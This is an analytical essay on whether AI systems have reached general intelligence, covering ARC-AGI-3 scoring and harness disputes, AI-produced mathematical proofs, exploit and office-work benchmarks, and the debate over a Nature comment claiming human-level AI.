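The foundation's documents differ on how the limit of 1.15 applies. The formula in the paper applies it to h/a before squaring, so a level could earn up to 1.32, although the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115 per cent. The current rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, limit a level's score to 1.15. The score in the example is the same under both versions because the agent never beat the baseline. If it had completed level 1 in 10 actions, it would have scored 21 per cent under the current rules and 22 per cent by the paper's formula.

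Allowing more than full marks on a level lets a player make up for a weak one. Someone who took 18 actions on each of the first four levels and 25 on the last would score 98 per cent. If each level were capped at full marks, the same play would score 88 per cent. The foundation introduced the higher limit in April 2026, along with the median baseline. Until then it had compared systems with the second-best person on each level, and in at least one level an early guess could put that standard out of reach, however well the player did afterwards.

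Some critics think the rules were designed to make machines look bad. In *momom2's shortform*, a series of forum comments, momom2 calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and under 1 per cent for AI "basically p-hacking", which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The complaint is fair about the human side, because the baseline includes only people who completed the level. For the last level of bp35, that was two of 14 players. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI uses the official game records to estimate that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. A model that scores 50 is therefore about as good as the average tester, and a score of 100 matches a typical successful player.

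The scoring rule alone does not account for the first models' low scores. The foundation stops an agent that takes five times the human median number of actions on a level, so an agent that finished every level just within this limit would score about 4 per cent. The first models scored less than that because they left most levels unfinished. The best of them averaged about 0.5 per cent, which is what an agent would score if it completed only the first level of a six-level game, using three times the baseline number of actions.

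### From under 1 per cent to 100

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4, GPT-5.4 0.2 and Grok 4.20 0.1. The next releases from OpenAI and Anthropic did not beat the top score. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7.

A much simpler program, StochasticGoose from the research group Tufa Labs, had done better on a preview of the games in 2025. It learned by trial and error which actions changed the screen and concentrated on those, and it won the preview competition with a score of 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. The foundation later found that the runner-up had also depended on trying as many actions as possible in the hope of a lucky combination, an approach the scoring rule penalises.

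The table gives the official scores of later models. The harness is either the foundation's standard one, which is the same for every company, or an adapter that uses the company's own methods for keeping track of a long session.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Company's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
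| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By December | 70.3% | 100% |

The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's annual results. Sol's 7.8 per cent and Astra's 99.9 per cent are not directly comparable because they were obtained with different harnesses, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. With the standard harness alone, the best score still rose from 0.5 to 81.2 per cent in about nine months.

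GPT-6 Astra also needed less practice than people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for several settings, which control how much the model reasons. The 99.9 per cent score came from the "high" setting. At the "max" setting, Astra scored 98.6 per cent with the adapter. It used fewer actions than the human baseline, which is the median player among those who completed the level, on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average.

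In a game where the player lengthens and shortens coloured parts, Astra made up a shorthand for its notes as it played. It wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record a plan for the parts with colours 8 and 10, and used similar notes for positions, rules and the places to click.

Leading models tended either to fail a game or, once they had worked out its rules, to finish it in about as many actions as people. Scores for a single game are therefore often close to either zero or the maximum. The result contradicted one of the foundation's predictions, that machines would need many more actions than people even when they could finish the games.

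### The dispute over harnesses

In its April paper, the foundation planned to report official scores without any custom harness, the software that engineers build around a model. It wanted to measure the model's general ability, and engineers can put a great deal of their own intelligence into a harness. As an extreme example, the foundation released a harness that replays human solutions and scores 100 per cent on the public games.

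It also hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses while they could see only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. A harness from a team at Duke University let the model write Python code to search the record of its own moves. This harness raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game tr87 from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but on bp35 the model scored 0 with or without it.

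The foundation concluded that models can read the screens, and that success with a harness on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. The example supports the first conclusion better than the second. The researchers had seen three games, but not tr87 or bp35, so the harness did carry over to one new game. And bp35 is harder for people too. Two out of 14 people finished it, compared with six out of 12 for tr87. An agent by the same four Duke researchers, which also searches game records with Python, scored 50.2 per cent on the whole public set, according to the ARC Prize community leaderboard.

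By July, several custom harnesses on that leaderboard had reached 99 or 100 per cent on the public games. They typically had a model write a program that imitated the game, test it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Their developers could study all 25 games as they worked, so these scores don't show how well the harnesses would do on private ones.

OpenAI objected to the standard harness, which discarded the private reasoning that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol produce before they reply. After each action, the model could see its earlier moves and the short notes that went with them, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 42 screens at most. The sixth level of the game vc33 takes about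 50 actions, so the harness could delete the start of that level before the model reached the end.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private thinking from one action to the next, and compaction replaces old material with a summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text. The new score was ten points below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

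According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation replied that it avoids company-specific settings to make comparisons fair. The two sides also disputed whether the foundation had run the test through an older interface that lacked some features. If it had, the comparison was less even than the foundation intended. Sol's 38.3 per cent is also not directly comparable with Opus 5's 30.2, because one comes from the public games and the other from the semi-private ones. The foundation's April paper describes the private games as much more difficult, but its current testing policy describes the public ones as harder.

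### Is a system's own memory task-specific help?

OpenAI's two settings are general tools, since they contain nothing about ARC-AGI-3 and the company also uses them for conversations and programming. A harness that listed the games' usual tricks would be different, because it would supply some of what the player has to discover.

The human testers had no notepad, but they remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. With the standard harness, a model is more like a person who forgets their reasoning after every move and has to rely on a few written notes. The adapter's memory conditions are closer to those in which people set the baseline, although a model can keep far more detail than people can hold in mind.

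GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that lost reasoning accounts for much of the gap between the harnesses. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every reasoning setting. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7 per cent at the highest setting, 17.5 at "low" and 35.2 with reasoning turned off. Astra may have done better with reasoning off than at "low" because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. The adapter also made the runs about 3.7 times as fast.

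The standard score is still useful because it lets the foundation compare companies under the same conditions and tests whether a model can decide for itself what is worth writing down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. Outsiders also can't inspect the reasoning that the adapter preserves. In principle, a company could hide game-specific advice in its own software, but the standard harness gives little protection against that either, because the model runs on the company's computers.

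How developers chose a general tool also matters. Letting a model search a record with Python is as general as letting it keep its reasoning, but the Duke team developed its harness by testing ideas on ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI changed its two settings after seeing its poor scores, though both were already standard in its products. A setting that a company had already fixed for all its users is less likely to reflect knowledge of the test than one that engineers picked because it raised the score.

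In September the foundation began to publish both results, clearly labelled. The adapter's score is the better guide to whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, because it doesn't penalise the model for reasoning that the test software has discarded. The standard score measures how well the model does when it has only its own notes to rely on.

### Systems built for the test

The foundation's annual competition, by contrast, lets entrants adapt their systems to the puzzles as much as they like, as long as they publish the code and the systems run without internet access. Entrants never see the private tasks.

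The 2026 ARC Prize results came out on 4 December. On ARC-AGI-2, Yi-Chia Chen of the Austrian research group Fields Model scored 91.25 per cent, compared with 24.03 for the previous year's winner. Three other teams passed 85 per cent, the threshold for a prize that had gone unclaimed in both earlier years. Tufa Labs, which had won the 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, won that contest with 72.56 per cent. According to the Austrian team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, Chen came second, 1.4 points behind Tufa Labs and almost 12 ahead of NVIDIA's third-placed team. Nobody won the $700,000 that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers for the first perfect score.

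These systems use several kinds of preparation at once. ARC Prize awarded its mid-year prize for ARC-AGI-3 to an entry by Tufa Labs in which a small open model played by writing and running Python. Faisal mentions another entrant whose model, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard with only 76 million weights, less than a two-thousandth as many as GPT-3. A model of that size can't know much about the world, so its score shows how far a system can get through preparation for these puzzles alone.

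The contest results therefore can't show whether a system could solve a new kind of problem, although the tasks were new to every entry. They do show that a high score on ARC-AGI no longer requires a very large general model. This makes it harder to infer general ability from a commercial model's score, unless its developers say how they trained it.

### What the games leave out

The score counts actions, which is a reasonable stand-in for E, the experience term in Chollet's formula, but it doesn't measure P, the term for prior knowledge. The foundation tries to keep P small by designing games that depend only on innate human ideas, but it can't inspect the companies' training data. A company could therefore make its model look like a fast learner by training it on millions of invented games. The foundation tries to discount scores that come from such training, but no published evidence shows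 whether OpenAI trained Astra in a similar way.

The scoring rule does not count computation, so a system can consider thousands of sequences of moves before it makes one without lowering its score. Astra's best run on the 55 semi-private games cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while a human tester cost about $13 per game plus the bonus for finishing. That difference would count against Astra under a definition such as Wang's, which makes limited resources part of intelligence. Prices for the same performance tend to fall quickly, so the difference may not last.

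The games also don't test whether learning persists. The standard harness carries a model's notes through one game, and a system could score 100 per cent without remembering anything from one game to the next. A new employee, by contrast, has to retain what they learn for months and apply it to different work.

The foundation acknowledges that the games are far simpler than the world. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, each game has a definite way to win, and a person can finish most of them in a few minutes. A player doesn't have to deal with other people, understand language or decide whether the goal is worth pursuing. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a perfect score would not prove that a system was an AGI, and it repeated the warning when Astra's score came close to perfect.

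The organisers of ARC-AGI are developing ARC-AGI-4 for release in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will focus on what they call the "invention gap", with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas instead of working out rules a game designer has already built in.

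## Do AI systems solve new problems in mathematics, software and everyday work without special preparation?

Unlike the ARC games, which their designers knew how to win, open research problems have no known answers that a developer could have put into a model's training data. Mathematics has thousands of such problems, and since May 2026 AI systems have solved some of the most famous. But finding a new answer can still depend on a lot of preparation. To judge these results, we need to know what kind of system produced them, how much people guided it, how often it failed and how its answers were checked.

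### From AlphaProof to general models

Google DeepMind built AlphaProof to write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and trained it by trial and error on millions of problems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a companion program for geometry solved a fourth. People first had to translate the problems into Lean. AlphaProof also practised on variations of the contest problems while working on them, which is a form of test-time training. It took up to three days on a problem, while students get nine hours for all six.

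Within a year, an experimental OpenAI model overtook it, solving five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad and writing its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said the model was a general-purpose reasoning system with no specific training on olympiad tasks, while critics complained that the company had disclosed little about its training data and costs.

Olympiad problems have known solutions, and their style is familiar from decades of past papers. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave AI developers ten research problems and a week to solve them. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, took the outcome as a sign that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. OpenAI judged that at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct. At first it also believed its answer to problem 2 was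 correct, but it changed its mind after other people analysed the answer. Its staff had also intervened during the week, so the result doesn't show what the models could have done alone.

### The unit distance problem

Three months later, an OpenAI model settled Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

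Erdős improved on this by shrinking the grid. In a grid with spacing 1, the point (0, 0) is √65 away from both (1, 8) and (4, 7), because 1 + 64 and 16 + 49 both equal 65. Swapping the coordinates and changing their signs gives 16 points at that distance. Shrinking the grid until this distance becomes 1 gives nearly every point in a large grid 16 neighbours at unit distance, which makes about 8n pairs. Using 1,105 in place of 65 gives 32 neighbours and about 16n pairs.

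Numbers that give each point more neighbours need bigger grids, so the gain comes slowly. Erdős's construction gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that every arrangement had this limitation. The model disproved this by constructing, for infinitely many values of n, sets of points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Because δ doesn't shrink, these sets eventually have more pairs than Erdős's grids, however small δ is. OpenAI (2026) reports that the mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

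The model's idea extends Erdős's. His grid points correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Algebraic number theory studies many richer number systems of this kind. The model took points from a region of fixed size in each of an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated systems. Number theorists had already proved that a suitable sequence exists. Sawin explains that the more natural approach, taking more and more points from a single system, only reproduces Erdős's bound, so it gives no sign that the choice of system matters.

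OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics, added software to search through proof strategies, or aimed it at this problem in particular. It ran the model on a collection of Erdős problems to see whether it could contribute to research. The model produced the argument in one go, and people then improved the writing with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

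Nine outside mathematicians checked, simplified and commented on the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Timothy Gowers, calls the conjecture the first famous open problem, at least in his mathematical circles, that AI has solved with no human intervention after training except to state the problem.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, says people missed the construction because finding it would have required a good mathematician to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős firmly believed, persist with other number systems, and know enough of the relevant theory to see that existing results would finish the job. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample of roughly this type. He thought of increasingly complicated systems but found them intimidating because they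 take a lot of time and often lead nowhere. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the nine of them could have found the answer in about the time they spent studying the model's, but nobody had a reason to assemble such a group.

Gowers suggests measuring how hard a proof is to find by the shortest series of hints, in bits, that would let experts reconstruct it. Without a hint of k bits, an expert can still try all 2ᵏ possibilities, so Gowers's rough measure of difficulty is 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time needed to finish the proof with the hint. "Look for a counterexample" is about one bit, since the alternative is to look for a proof, though it should count for more when nearly everyone believes the conjecture. Gowers guesses that the series would be fairly short for this proof, and he thinks it would be much longer for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture, which brought surprising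 ideas into the field.

He was relieved that the model had found a counterexample and not a proof, though he did not expect the relief to last long. He could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a later system that came close to the same argument. It is a harness in which many agents work on one problem and pass partial results, objections and failed attempts from round to round. Its developers ran it on the unit distance problem using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, and after 15 rounds it had produced a 22-page draft built around the same central idea. ARC Prize had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in March, so the model is unlikely to have seen a proof published in May. However, the harness's developers knew that the conjecture was false, and any hint of this in their instructions would have removed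 one of the main obstacles.

### How often the models fail

Wood warns that a celebrated proof doesn't show how many times AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, says the best autonomous results have come from running models on whole lists of problems, some of which they solve, whereas a mathematician chooses a few questions and tries to understand them deeply.

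OpenAI's next big release, on 6 October 2026, contained results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on about 9 per cent of them. It presented 63 per cent of these results as full solutions, which gives a rough success rate of one in 17 problems attempted. Each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, at a cost that Leech and colleagues very roughly put at $100 to $1,000.

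One in 17 is a low rate, but these were major problems that mathematicians had left unsolved. Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the solutions as worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples and the rest were general proofs, contrary to the hope Gowers had expressed less than five months earlier that machines would mainly be good at finding counterexamples.

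Complete Lean certificates accompanied 42 per cent of the results. A certificate guarantees that the proof proves the formal statement, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the original problem. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. It published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell how much the wording of the prompts helped with the others.

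An earlier set of ten results, from August, came from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI later sold as a general product. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing. It also quotes a researcher who said that attempts on other major problems had failed.

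The August results also show how much a new solution can depend on existing work. OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress on the main result of each problem for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The solutions can't have been in the training data, but important steps toward them may have been.

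### Local smoothing and 3-SAT

Two results from October seem to have needed more invention. In 1991, Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which says that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so the focusing at a typical moment is much milder than in the worst case. Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved it for waves in two dimensions in 2019. An OpenAI model proved it in every dimension on 18 October 2026, and the company had a Lean version the next day. The proof also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension, Kakeya's and Stein's restriction conjecture, because both follow from local smoothing.

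The key step was a newly constructed auxiliary equation, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). In May, Gowers had said that a major new idea from a machine would have disturbed him. A new equation that leads to a proof of a conjecture in every dimension comes much closer to such an idea than the unit distance proof did. OpenAI released the proof as it had the October batch, by putting the model's text and the Lean version online. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as a form of raw research data that specialists still have to turn into understanding.

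The other result is an algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of n on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions that each involve at most three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. Cleverer methods take fewer, but in all the previously known ones, each extra switch multiplied the work by some fixed factor. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that this was unavoidable, and hundreds of papers relied on it. The new algorithm takes 2^o(n) steps, or 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n, so the average factor per switch falls towards 1 as the problems get larger.

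Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI's system found a nearly identical refutation the same day, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, and both companies verified their proofs in Lean. Since two rival systems found the argument, it was probably not a lucky accident. Both had presumably learned from much the same literature, so the proof may have been, in Gowers's terms, only a short series of hints away from that literature.

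Experts were also less united than on the unit distance problem. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Ryan Williams of MIT says he had publicly doubted the hypothesis and felt vindicated. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose it, would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof.

### What people contributed

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described general models working with little or no human guidance, but the amount of help varied between results. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of a run on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. The model worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming tool, and tried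 650 ideas, none of which worked.

Sumner told the model to try again. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts and made thousands of numerical checks. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they found a new lower bound in the theory of the same function. Staff mathematicians and a check in Lean confirmed the bound. Scientific American described the human contribution as little more than encouragement. Sumner's second request contained no mathematics, but Sumner, not the model, decided to continue after 650 failures.

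In an account quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, OpenAI describes how its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions and is one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. On 1 September, the company heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been resolved, and it set an internal model to work on all the open ones. The agents finished 88 hours after the first of them started, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof in Lean. The rumour gave the agents no method, but it was still a hint, because it gave OpenAI a reason to use a lot of computing on problems it might otherwise have thought hopeless. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) adds that the model behind the proof was more capable than Astra, so the result isn't evidence of what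 Astra could do alone.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, in November 2026, depended far more on a person. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had secretly planned since his student days to work on the problem and tried to master every tool that might help. In a statement quoted in Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026), he says he had the idea of combining two quite different methods that already worked together in a much simpler setting. He guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem, and Claude then "far outpaced" him.

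His attempt to write the argument out for human readers passed 250,000 pages. The Lean version has 17 million lines, according to Mint's *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. Much of that work was beyond any person, but Alpöge chose the setting, and the unit distance model had no such help. The most famous of these results is therefore weaker evidence of unaided problem-solving than several of the others.

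### Software flaws from after the training data

Mathematicians can usually tell whether somebody has already solved a problem. It is harder to tell whether a software task is new, because so much code and commentary is online. OpenAI ran into this difficulty when it tested whether GPT-6 Astra could turn software flaws into working attacks.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5. Both models ran without the safeguards that normally block such requests. OpenAI acknowledged that the models might have met these flaws in training, so it built a new set of flaws from June to August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0 per cent on the new set and Sol scored 5.5. The recent flaws may be harder, or OpenAI may have scored them more strictly, so familiarity may not explain the whole drop. Still, anyone relying on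 the older set would have greatly overestimated how well either model handled recent flaws. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI also used SRE-Bench, a new benchmark in which a model has to work out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. Astra solved 88.0 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt and 99.2 per cent within four, while Sol solved 55.9 and 68.7 per cent. If Sol's failures had been random, four attempts would have raised its score to about 96 per cent (1 − 0.441⁴). Instead, Sol failed all four attempts at most of the tasks it failed the first time, much as METR found with GPT-5 on long tasks. Extra attempts therefore help a system fairly little when it lacks an idea that the task needs.

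### Office and computer work

In office work, each task may be new while the type of task is thoroughly familiar. Three benchmarks test whether an agent can carry out such work on a computer:

- OSWorld 2.0 has an agent operate ordinary programs. The scores below come from the tasks that need no internet access, and they include partial credit for unfinished work.
- Agents' Last Exam sets professional tasks that an agent has to carry out with computer software.
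- AutomationBench tests workflows that run across several business applications, such as updating customer records after an email.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 55.5% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 26.9% | 41.4% |

OSWorld gives partial credit, so Astra's score of 72.6 per cent doesn't mean that it finished nearly three quarters of the tasks. Its clearest improvement over Sol there was in speed, at about 40 minutes per task compared with 75. On AutomationBench it more than doubled Sol's score and was ten points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, the best of Anthropic's models in OpenAI's comparison, but it still failed most of the benchmark.

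These scores reflect special preparation. OpenAI attributes Astra's progress in professional work partly to "targeted training for professional environments", which resembles the practice on millions of invented card games in the earlier example. The benchmark tasks may be new to the model, but its developers had prepared it for that kind of work.

Even with this preparation, Astra did much worse on business workflows than on ARC's unfamiliar games, where it scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's adapter. The tests use different scales, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that novelty is not the main obstacle in office work. A game has a few simple controls and one goal, and the player knows when it has won. A workflow can involve many records and unstated rules, and the agent may not find out that it has updated the wrong customer. The agents that OpenAI's own researchers use similarly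 finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help.

OpenAI has also changed the tools around the model. In Codex, Astra can keep notes when its context window fills up and search earlier windows for details missing from the notes. These tools are general, like the settings OpenAI used for the ARC games, and they matter most in long tasks.

### Knowledge and exact feedback

*ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published before most of these results appeared, claims that reasoning models can automate any field, given enough knowledge of the field and exact feedback on answers. It also treats these two conditions as close to necessary.

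Mathematics meets both conditions, since it has a huge written record and programs can check proofs, and models have made their most striking discoveries there. The unit distance proof combined existing theorems, and at least two of the August solutions used recent ideas. Yet the 4,000 problems in OpenAI's October run also met both conditions, and the model produced nothing publishable on nine tenths of them. Recent software flaws are similar, since a computer can test whether an attack works and models know a great deal about programming, but Astra succeeded on only 39 per cent. Companies seem able to make progress by training where the two conditions hold, but that doesn't guarantee success on any given problem.

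Games such as ARC's are the best test of whether knowledge is necessary, because they give exact feedback but require almost no outside knowledge. In March, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored close to zero on the ARC games, although with a harness it could find the central idea of a research proof. The paper's explanation would predict this. Astra's near-perfect score in September doesn't match that prediction, unless OpenAI had trained Astra on many similar games. The explanation therefore fits the models of early 2026 better than those of the autumn.

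The unit distance problem is further evidence that human reasoning depends on knowledge too, because many able people who worked on it lacked some of the number theory that solved it. Litt attributes some missed discoveries of this sort to specialisation. People can learn a new field when they need it, but a model can too, to some extent, by reading about it or experimenting during a task.

The paper also judged that machines were far from producing innovations that change a field, and that they remained "bottlenecked by human intelligence". The new equation in the local smoothing proof is evidence against the first claim, though it is too early to know how much mathematicians will build on it. The second claim fits the work on the Riemann hypothesis, where Alpöge supplied the approach, but not the unit distance problem, where people supplied only the question.

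The paper's explanation has held up best for work without exact feedback. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful, although the models' training data must have included a great deal about evaluation. But such work is also hard to test, because it has no exact answers. AutomationBench and OSWorld need results that a tester can score, so they tend to leave out decisions such as whether a project is worth doing or how to handle an unhappy colleague. The scores for office work therefore probably reflect the part of the job that suits AI training best.

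## Has AGI arrived?

By 2023, years before a machine proved a famous conjecture or finished an ARC game, some researchers thought AGI had arrived. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* traces the explicit claim to *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from that year that described GPT-4 solving unfamiliar tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, went further the same year and compared chatbots with ENIAC, the American computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people could program it for many kinds of calculation, and it now counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

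Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that chatbots were already general in the topics, tasks, languages and kinds of input they could handle. Above all, they argued, chatbots could follow new instructions. One of their examples is the "equiantonym", an invented term for a pair of opposite words with the same number of letters, such as "warm" and "cool". A user can explain the idea in a sentence and ask a chatbot for more examples. Earlier systems did only the jobs their engineers had planned for.

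The claim covered only information tasks that people can pose and answer in ordinary language and whose results they can measure. That leaves out much of the work that AI systems still fail at, such as designing a useful evaluation. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also overstated how well the models of 2023 handled new problems, even among the tasks the claim covered. Those models did poorly on the ARC puzzles, which fall within the claim because a tester can write them out as text and mark the answers exactly.

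### The argument in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues made the case again in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (February 2026). The four academics work in philosophy, data science and linguistics. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do. A system needs breadth (ability in several fields) and depth (strong performance within them). They set no exact threshold and reason from clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

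Chen and colleagues argue by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that we judge whether other people understand from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. Suppose a new colleague solves unfamiliar problems in ten subjects. She might have memorised the answers, but that becomes less plausible with every problem, and general intelligence soon becomes the better explanation. Chen and colleagues want us to judge machines in the same way.

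They sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs

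They judged that leading models had reached the expert level, and didn't require the superhuman level because few people reach it. The mathematical proofs of the following autumn make a fair case that AI has now reached the superhuman level in mathematics, but this is depth in one field, and most doubts about AGI concern breadth.

Chen and colleagues spend much of their comment rejecting proposed requirements for AGI. They argue that a machine needn't know everything, since no person does, and that it needn't resemble a human brain or be a superintelligence. They also treat a body, independent goals, efficient learning and commercial profit as inessential.

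### Objections to the argument

The comment answers ten objections. The best known is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one commenter made this objection in statistical terms, arguing that models can interpolate between known examples but can't extrapolate beyond them. The commenter said that models could write a Beatles song in the style of Webern, but that nobody had reason to expect original proofs from them. About three months later, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture.

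Another commenter in the same discussion explained that the distinction is hard to apply because a model represents each input with a very long list of numbers. With so many dimensions, almost every new input lies outside the region that the training examples enclose, so in that sense models extrapolate all the time. The proofs refute the prediction that a model couldn't find new answers, though they don't show how it finds them.

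Agency is a harder case. Chen and colleagues accept that models don't set their own goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when somebody asked. Will Conner, a commenter at Daily Nous, thinks it plausible that a general intelligence must form new goals when its situation changes and pursue them adaptively, and objects that the oracle example assumes otherwise. Goertzel and Pennachin's definition asked for autonomous self-control, while Hendrycks and colleagues' list contains nothing like it. The issue also has practical consequences, since Claude carried on after 650 failed ideas about the Riemann hypothesis because Jarred Sumner decided it should.

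The comment argues that requiring a body is biased towards human beings. It mentions an alien who communicates by radio and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story replied at Daily Nous that the comment had itself defined general intelligence by what people can do, and people's minds control their bodies. Requiring only "almost all" tasks might leave room for a machine that can't move, but then somebody has to decide how much a machine may lack.

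The comment also plays down the huge amount of data that models need, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year. This argument works for definitions based on what a system can do, but not for Chollet's, under which the faster learner is more intelligent if both had equal prior knowledge and practised a similar amount each year. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC games answer the objection about data better than the chess example does, because Astra needed fewer moves than a typical successful player. However, nobody outside OpenAI knows how much relevant practice it had in training.

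### Can behaviour be enough?

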